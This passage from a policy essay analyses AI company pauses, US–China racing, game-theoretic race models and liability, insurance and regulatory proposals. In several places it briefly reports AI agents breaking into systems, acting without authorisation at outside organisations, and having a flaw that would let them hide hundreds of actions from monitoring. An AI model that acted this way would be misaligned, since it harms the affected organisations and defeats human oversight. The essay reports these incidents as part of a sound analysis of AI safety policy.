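On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, or later if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, WPXI reports. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker.

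This delay is harder to explain as damage control than the summer pauses, because it did not directly follow an accident. It also appears to go beyond what the lead clause in Anthropic's policy required. The clause did not require the company to wait if it had no significant lead in November. If it led by a few months, six weeks was a large part of that lead, which is why Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

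Anthropic said it would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait should give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks a 14-day wait is trivial. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic will lose control of its AI after six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each generation would then postpone the disaster by 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

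The rule slows research even less than Häggström's figure implies. He assumes that no progress happens during the wait, but Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work 25 percent faster. In a 14-day wait, they would still do the work that would take about 11 days with the new model, so each wait would set them back roughly 3 days, and six waits about 17. Even if the new model doubled their speed, six waits would delay them by only 42 days.

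The rule makes more sense as an inspection period, because two weeks of testing might reveal a serious fault. OpenAI's agents found many weaknesses in the company's defences during an 11-day pause. But other faults take much longer to notice. Google's break-ins happened in May and became public only in September, and Anthropic had to search through 141,000 test runs to find its own break-ins. Two weeks would also help little if Anthropic learned something alarming but had no plan to deal with it.

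Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, without conditions. Amodei would presumably reply, as he does to calls for a pause, that stopping is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. Amodei also thinks AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

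The difference between the two waiting periods is a useful clue to the strength of rivalry. Anthropic will accept 14 days alone and asks for 60 to 90 days if everyone must wait, so the wait it accepts alone is about a fifth of the one it says it wants for everyone. Gan's model implies a difference in the same direction. But only the 14-day wait holds Anthropic back today. A company can ask for a strict law without giving anything up, and it may also expect that the law will never pass.

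### Other reasons to slow down

Fear of regulation, rather than real caution, could also explain OpenAI's August measures. A week before OpenAI announced them, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the companies demanding that they stop developing AI, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian article that relays a Guardian report. OpenAI may well have wanted to look responsible. But if it stopped some jobs immediately after the July attack, as it says, Sanders's letter can't explain the first steps. OpenAI's account is harder to check because, according to The Insider, the company would not say when it had begun to slow down.

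Liability probably mattered as well. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. Anthropic said its delay was partly meant to protect its model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A thief who copied them could use the model without paying to train it. Better protection keeps dangerous systems away from criminals and also stops competitors from getting a very expensive product.

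In both cases, much of the danger would have fallen on the company itself. The pauses are therefore good evidence that AI companies respond to harm they would suffer themselves, but much weaker evidence about the hazard externality, the harm that would fall on others.

A shortage of computing power is another possible motive, because a company could present a lack of chips as caution. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 version of ChatGPT in September to save capacity for existing ones, so chips were evidently scarce. But OpenAI had restarted its largest training run two weeks earlier, so it was turning customers away while it trained. Scarcity also doesn't explain why the company took on monitoring that used more computing power, or why it gave safety research priority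 when it restarted its jobs.

Staff may have had more influence. Days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Altman told employees that OpenAI might slow down. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His post had more than 150 million views, according to Exame, and two more researchers who had left Anthropic and Google DeepMind then spoke out. A company that depends on a few hundred researchers has good commercial reasons to reassure them, even if its executives think the researchers worry too much.

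Some critics think the large companies want to hold back smaller ones. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluding from years of covering technology companies that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". Freedom Bunker reports that after the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that developers who can afford many lawyers would write the rules and shut out competitors.

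Self-interest explains companies' requests for regulation better than it explains their pauses. A legal waiting period may burden small developers more than large ones, but a large developer that delays its own training gives smaller ones more time to catch up. A company could also sincerely fear the danger and still prefer rules that suit it, so evidence of self-interest doesn't prove that the fear is insincere.

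Companies may also issue warnings for publicity. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, observes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 kept appearing close to product launches or share sales. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a company has a dozen such events a year, spread evenly, nearly 70 percent of days fall within ten days of one.

The post makes a better point when it says that Anthropic delayed a model that would earn money later, while the products customers were about to buy arrived on time. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and two more models came out on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. Anthropic had made a larger commercial sacrifice earlier in the year, if Amodei is right that it probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back a Mythos model from February to June.

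### What outsiders can check

Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates of its pretraining run. Tech Trenches still believes that the company moved the run, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But large technical projects often start late, and Anthropic had not published the November date beforehand, so nobody can tell whether the run would otherwise have started on time.

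The same problem affects the claim in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The loss depends on what would have happened without the pause, which nobody can observe. The 11-day pause may have set OpenAI back by less than 11 days if engineers used it for work they would have had to do later, or by more if it disrupted several projects that depended on each other.

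Under Gan's assumed figures, finishing a month later reduces a racing company's expected payoff by 2.75 percent. An eleven-day delay would then reduce it by about 1 percent, and a six-week delay by nearly 4 percent. A selfish company would accept such a loss if the delay reduced its own chance of ruin by about as much. Companies could therefore take short pauses like these even under quite strong rivalry, so the pauses don't show whether any company would stop for a year.

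Even with the pauses, AI progress may not have slowed overall. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of AI. At double the pace, a company finishes a year's worth of its earlier work in six months, so a six-week delay would cancel about a quarter of the six months saved. METR's estimate comes from outside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches.

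Outsiders have checked little of the safety work either. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

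Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". OpenAI says it now makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies keep to similar standards. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although competitors could use the information. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have much the same access as its staff. Outsiders could check the next delay without relying on Anthropic's word if these evaluators reported when pretraining began, what the company had improved by then, and which jobs used each new model in its first 14 days.

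## Does rivalry between the United States and China force the pace?

AI executives who say they would like to go slower often cite China as the reason they can't. Amodei did so at Davos, and in his September essay he left coordination with authoritarian governments for last.

States compete on harsher terms than companies do. They compete for security as well as money, and a state that comes second may lose the means to defend itself. Companies can sue each other over a broken contract or ask their government for a common rule, but no court can make the United States or China keep a promise. A rival's lead can also look threatening even if the rival wants it only for protection. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind.

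Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI could make this dilemma worse. Governments can count planes and missiles, but their tests of what an AI system can do are imprecise, so both sides may misjudge who is ahead. Some analysts fear that AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such a search. Even if he is right, the fear could make a government quicker to strike in a crisis.

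Concern for their own citizens gives governments one reason to be more careful than companies. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and China about 17 percent, so each could still ignore most victims of a global disaster, but a company that counts only its own losses ignores nearly all of them.

### Washington's case for staying ahead

In September 2026, while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American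 laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The United States also tries to slow China down. Training frontier AI takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and the US government decides which American chips China may buy. In November, the most advanced one allowed was the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. On 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department acted against Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

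Chinese developers are close enough to worry Washington. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The later figure of four months is for downloadable models, and many of the best of these are Chinese. It does not prove that the gap has narrowed, because it compares different groups of models. China is further behind in chips. Bessent thinks it is "probably many years behind", though he has a reason to present the export controls as a success.

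If Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, each company's closest competitor is usually another American company. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably still race each other if every Chinese laboratory closed. China may therefore affect their pace mainly by giving the US government a reason not to impose a common rule on them.

Export controls could ease that pressure or add to it. They could lengthen the American lead, which would give American developers more time for safety work if they chose to use it that way. But the controls give China a reason to build its own chips. Trump acknowledged this on 20 November, saying that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

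### What China is aiming at

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes the story that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They see no clear public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they don't see the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

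Chinese policy emphasizes using AI more than building the most powerful system. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for the use of AI agents and similar products to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but sets no date for a superhuman system. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as the company's goal, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, spoke in September 2025 of going beyond AGI to superintelligence.

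A public plan is limited evidence of what a government wants, since governments can keep projects secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. A country short of chips might also stress applications because it can't yet win the other contest. China's purchases are a somewhat better clue. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China tries to develop its own chips. A government that expected the race to end within a year or two would probably want every chip it could get. One that expected a long rivalry, and feared that Washington might cut off its supply, would accept a delay to become self-sufficient in chips.

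The United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race either. It allowed the sale of H200s to China, and Trump told Fox News in November that China might be able to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years. American leaders would be unlikely to sell China chips that help it catch up if they were sure that a lead of a few months would decide which country dominated the world.

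Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from technology companies, which gain from lighter regulation. In August 2026, for example, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The companies' interest doesn't settle whether the threat is real, since a company can exaggerate a real threat. But talk of a race can help cause one, because if China's leaders come to believe that the United States is racing to dominate them, they will have a good reason to race as well.

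### The missile gap

The United States has raced to close an imaginary lead before. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about mass production of missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was ahead. A new estimate in September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four.

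The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders now had a real gap to close, and by about 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans. This shows that an arms race can outlast the mistake that helped to start it, although each side also had other reasons to build, including the humiliation Soviet leaders felt after the Cuban missile crisis.

A similar mistake about AI might take longer to correct, because satellites can't photograph an algorithm. But Chinese companies let anyone download and test many of their best models, while outsiders had no such access to Soviet missiles. China could have a large hidden lead, but only if a secret programme had moved far ahead of the country's leading companies with fewer good chips than American developers have.

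### The Manhattan Trap

Even if the United States and China are in a race, racing may be a mistake. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman examine the two beliefs that make the strongest case for a race. One is that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally.

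Katzke and Futerman argue that the same two beliefs make racing self-defeating. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, China's leaders would know this and might attack American data centres or start a war before the project was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat another state would also be extremely dangerous if its builders lost control of it, and haste makes losing control more likely. If the United States won the race and its builders kept control, whoever commanded the system could still overpower American courts, voters and legislatures, destroying the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

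They conclude that the two countries are in a coordination game they call a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

One reply is that a state may prefer its own risky success to a rival's. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think this way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

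An example with invented numbers shows how far this reply holds. Suppose a state values its own victory at 100, a secure draw in which both sides hold back at 60, and either a rival's victory or a disaster at 0. If the rival races, the state should race too, because any chance of victory is better than none. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 100 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so the state should race only if the total chance of disaster, from war or from loss of control, is below 40 percent.

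"Better dead than Red" is therefore a reason to match a rival that is racing, but not a reason to reject a joint halt. Whether the state would cheat on a halt depends on how much it prefers victory to a draw and how dangerous it thinks racing alone would be. With these numbers, a 10 percent chance of losing control would not deter it from cheating. For Katzke and Futerman's argument to hold in that case, there must also be a substantial risk of war, or the state must value victory less because of what victory might do to democracy at home.

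The risk of war is hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would lightly attack another nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless research, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a conflict to begin.

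If Chinese leaders don't take superintelligence seriously, they have little reason to attack, and the trap is weaker. But they also have little reason to race, so the United States would have less to fear from going slowly. Racing would make sense only if Chinese leaders were alarmed enough to speed up their own research but not enough to attack.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a lead so that it could later use some of that lead to work on safety. His argument agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can take more precautions when it is further ahead. The plan works only if the leader slows down once it is ahead, and if its rival neither catches up nor attacks in the meantime. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has pursued dominance in AI while showing little concern for whether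 a superintelligent system would be under control.

### When going first beats waiting for ruin

The economist David Tan makes a more pessimistic argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the model in which a shared loss cancels out. Tan applies it mainly to the United States and China. In the model, two equally capable states can each deploy AGI, and the winner takes nearly everything.

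Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of deployment, *D* the harm a disaster does to each state and *π* the chance that the system is safe. If the loser gets nothing, deploying first is worth *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, while letting the rival deploy is worth −(1 − *π*)*D*. The difference is *πV* − *I*, because *D* cancels out.

Suppose winning is worth 100, deployment costs 8 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If a disaster would cost each state 1,000, deploying first has an expected value of −128, and letting the rival deploy first has an expected value of −200. A state that is certain its rival will deploy therefore goes first, even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls the range of prizes that produces this result the "suicide region". Here it runs from 10, above which going first is better than letting the rival do so, to 260, above which deployment has a positive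 expected value.

Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, whereas holding back in the AI race does not protect a state from its rival's accident. With the same numbers, a first strike would have to be worth at least 260, and that threshold would rise with the harm of a war.

The result depends on the state being certain that its rival will deploy. Suppose instead that the rival might hold back, and that each state gets 0 if neither deploys. The last column of the table shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before waiting becomes the better choice.

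| Harm to each state from a disaster | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Chance of restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −28 | −100 | 72% |
| 1,000 | −128 | −200 | 36% |
| 2,000 | −328 | −400 | 18% |

As Tan's argument implies, going first always beats coming second by 72. But a greater danger makes waiting easier to justify, because a state that deploys gives up the chance that nobody will deploy. The size of the disaster is irrelevant only if a state sees no chance that its rival will hold back.

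A RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon (2025) found that mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster would exceed the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes states deciding whether to start a race, while his describes a race already under way, in which each state assumes the other will accelerate. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the United States and China are already in such a race, and the doubts about China's aims suggest that they aren't.

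Distrust of the rival's safety standards makes restraint harder. Suppose a state thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe but its rival's only 70 percent. With a harm of 1,000, letting the rival deploy is now worth −300. For restraint to make sense, the state now needs a 57 percent chance that the rival will also hold back, up from 36 percent. Both governments can believe this about each other. The people who most fear a disaster may then be the ones who most want to deploy first.

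A lead may also be worth less than Tan assumes. In the example with equal safety standards, a state no longer has a reason to go first if the loser keeps 45 percent of the prize. Some analysts think espionage would soon erase any advantage, so a state that came second might keep a substantial share.

### The talks since September

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Washington promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026", according to the government statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network and China took it for an attack.

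Bessent described a more ambitious agenda on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods is a sensible first step because it can make both countries' systems safer without either giving up much of its lead. Rendall and colleagues also think joint safety research could succeed where attempts to restrict AI fail.

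Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, within the deadline. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, but the news coverage describes talks between the two leaders, not a session at which experts compared testing methods.

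Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Because the agreement covers only military use, even good monitoring would not limit how fast companies develop AI.

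On 20 November, Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, because the technology "may be too super". He had attacked "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen that same week, so the announcement suggests that Washington's opposition to limits is less fixed than it sounds in speeches. But he gave no details, and guardrails are easy to promise before anyone has to obey them. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also had to settle the future of their tariff truce.

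## Which changes in incentives would slow the work or make it safer?

Some measures would make a developer pay for more of the harm it risks. Some would let it slow down without falling behind its rivals, and others would change what it earns from safety and capability. A measure that acts on one cause may leave the others unchanged.

| Measure | Cause it acts on | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
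|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Hazard externality | A developer pays for more of the harm | The advantage of coming first |
| Audits | Hazard externality | Developers take more precautions | The advantage of coming first |
| Waiting periods and safety thresholds for everyone | Contest | Caution no longer means falling behind | Rivals outside the law's reach |
| Fewer developers, or one public project | Contest | There are fewer rivals to fear | Foreign rivals and the builder's own impatience |
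| Safety rewards and purchase conditions | Prize | Safety work earns more | The reward for capability |
| Dearer or subsidised computing power | Prize | Research costs more or less | Each developer's choice between safety and speed |

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, directly addresses the hazard externality. But it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay, as in the earlier example of bankruptcy. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit, known as the judgment-proof problem, in 1986.

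Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, and an AI company has $1.5 trillion to lose, about what Anthropic was worth at its offer price. A precaution that cut the chance of the disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would save society $50 billion on average, but would save the company only $7.5 billion. If the precaution cost $20 billion, the company would refuse it, even though society as a whole would gain far more than that.

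Frontier developers are now valuable enough for liability to matter in smaller disasters. Anthropic is worth more than the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei fears a group of runaway agents could cause. But much of that value is expected growth, which a disaster might wipe out before any court reached a verdict. A lawsuit would then add less to the company's losses than one would expect from its share price.

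Amodei supports liability but wants it to depend on fault. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that companies should pay when they fail to exercise reasonable care, and that obeying AI legislation should not shield them. Under a fault rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing if its system causes harm anyway. In the example, the remaining risk is a 0.5 percent chance of $10 trillion of harm, or $50 billion on average, and the company can ignore it when deciding how soon to build the system. Strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, would make the company consider that harm too, but only up to the value of its assets.

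Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed charging companies before a disaster for the harm they couldn't pay for afterward. When an AI system did limited harm but could have caused a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. The company in the example can't pay $8.5 trillion of the harm. If there are a thousand near misses for every disaster, an extra $8.5 billion in damages for each near miss would restore the missing incentive.

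The attack on Hugging Face would be a natural candidate for punitive damages. But the right payment depends on how many such accidents happen for every disaster, and nobody knows whether that number is ten or ten thousand. American courts might also reject the payment as too large, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's loss.

Heavy penalties would also give companies a reason to hide accidents. Google disclosed its break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them. Requiring companies to report accidents, with a larger penalty for hiding them, would reduce this problem. The penalties should apply only to harm outside the company, because a developer that had to pay for every alarming result in a sealed test would run fewer tests.

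### When insurance makes companies safer

Compulsory insurance turns a possible future loss into an annual premium. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when this reduces harm. Insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers counter it by leaving part of the loss with the customer, inspecting its work, charging more for risky behaviour and refusing claims after gross negligence. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Insurance makes companies safer only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

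Suppose a developer must buy an insurance policy that pays $200 billion after a disaster, and the insurer charges the average payout. With a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, the annual premium is $2 billion. If the insurer can see that the developer has halved that chance, the premium falls to $1 billion, saving the developer $1 billion a year. If the insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones and charges them all $1.5 billion, extra care doesn't lower the premium.

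Trout sees the most promise in insurance against catastrophes that harm people other than customers, since customers already punish companies for products that hurt them. Trout recommends a law that would cover only catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. It would encourage the major developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want its rivals to be strictly inspected. A single insurer would also have no competitor that could win business by underpricing the danger. The law would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover, because they would leave all the risk with that company.

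The members of a mutual might still agree on lax inspections that suited them all. No insurer could pay $10 trillion, and there are no past cases from which to calculate the chance of losing control of AI. A $200 billion policy would cover only losses that Anthropic might be able to bear itself, so the benefit would have to come from the inspections or from correcting the overconfidence that Trout finds common in young industries. The policy would change the incentives of a smaller developer more, because it would cover harm that the developer could never pay for. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but it did not fund the research.

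Mowshowitz calls liability a vital tool but says it isn't enough on its own. Gan's model supports this, because companies in it would still compete to finish first even if they took into account all the harm they risked doing to one another.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

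- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, especially for hacking, biological and chemical dangers. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes its own assessment.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and oversees repairs.

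The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason not to upset its client.

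Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) says in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord is in many ways a positive step but leaves questions unanswered. Basu (2026) is more critical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describing its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

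In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company can still choose how much computing power to put into capability research and coming first is worth as much as before. Audits could make the race less dangerous by getting companies to do more safety research. If every company in the model raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But the companies would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. By Gan's formula, the takeoff period would then shrink from 18 months to about 16.

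A common limit on capability research would reduce the danger even without more safety research. With a 10 percent limit, the chance of catastrophe would be 52 percent and the takeoff period would last about 28 months. With a 5 percent limit, the chance would fall to 40 percent and the period would lengthen to about 33 months. Both limits are much less extreme than the near halt that the companies in Gan's model would choose if they decided together.

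Gan probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up in response to audits. If they put 75 percent of their computing power into capability research and 25 percent into safety, they would have none left to serve customers. This doesn't reduce their payoffs in the model, because Gan leaves out current sales, but a company with expenses like Anthropic's could not do it. On the other hand, the accord does not require companies to increase safety research fivefold, or by any other amount.

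If companies race mainly because they distrust one another, audits might also slow them, since credible reports of a rival's restraint could persuade a company to hold back too. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may never learn of any restraint.

### Waiting periods and safety thresholds

Two months after signing the accord, Amodei proposed a law that would bind every frontier developer. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) describe its five principles:

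- Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of selling it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed independent bodies would test models for dangers such as biological misuse, hacking and loss of control. The government could block unsafe models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, an arrangement that Amodei compares to bank supervision.
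- For 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model, a developer could not use it to make future models more capable. There would be narrow exceptions for safety work.
- Authorities could stop the training or use of highly capable models that did not meet safety standards.

Amodei doesn't think companies can police themselves. Even if most of them work safely, one that breaks the rules can endanger the public, as in aviation or medicine.

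He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. The comparison fits because the wait slows research more when a new model would speed it up more. If a new model lets researchers work *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *L* days delays their work by *L*(1 − 1/*s*) days. A 90-day wait delays it by 18 days if the new model would make them 25 percent faster, 45 days if it would double their speed, and 81 days if it would make them ten times as fast.

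The waiting period therefore does little as long as each new model speeds up research only modestly. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is probably right about the waiting period, but the power to halt training could have a much larger effect, depending on where regulators set the standard.

If the law makes every company wait, none of them falls behind its rivals by waiting. But coming first would still be valuable, so companies would compete in whatever ways the law allowed. They could buy more computing power, or make many small improvements to an old model and claim that none of them made it a new model.

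OpenAI published its own proposals on the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wants limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the lowest threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can monitor the model. OpenAI says shared standards are essential so that more cautious developers don't fall behind.

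Unlike a waiting period, a safety threshold does not expire. A developer can pass it only by proving that its safeguards work, so safety research becomes the quickest route to a better product. Clinical trials play the same role for drug companies. But developers will aim for whatever the test measures, as drug companies do with surrogate endpoints.

OpenAI would measure capability using perplexity alongside other evaluations. If a model gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a lower number means better prediction. But a developer might train a model to be a far better hacker without making it any better at predicting text, so perplexity alone could miss a dangerous advance. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

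### Objections to a common rule

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't judge models case by case, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. If regulators tried, companies might continue dangerous work with official approval. This is a serious objection to Amodei's plan for testing and to OpenAI's thresholds. It matters less for the waiting period, which applies regardless of test results.

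Regulators may also abuse their power. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never addresses how to control the officials who could switch it off. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, in which it labelled the company a supply-chain risk, makes this worry more plausible, because a government with power over training could use that power to punish a company for refusing military work. A waiting period fixed by law gives officials less discretion than a power to halt training, though Amodei would let them extend the waiting period.

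Le Pogam's other objection, that large developers would write the rules and shut out competitors, is stronger against testing and licensing than against a waiting period for only the most capable models. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report, says that Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement, but they had been volatile since the company's listing, so the rise is weak evidence that investors were not alarmed.

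Delay would also postpone the benefits of AI. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and a catastrophe could kill everyone, about 8 billion people. A one-year delay would then save lives on average if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. By this estimate, delay would be worthwhile even if the danger is fairly small, but only if people use the extra time to make AI safer.

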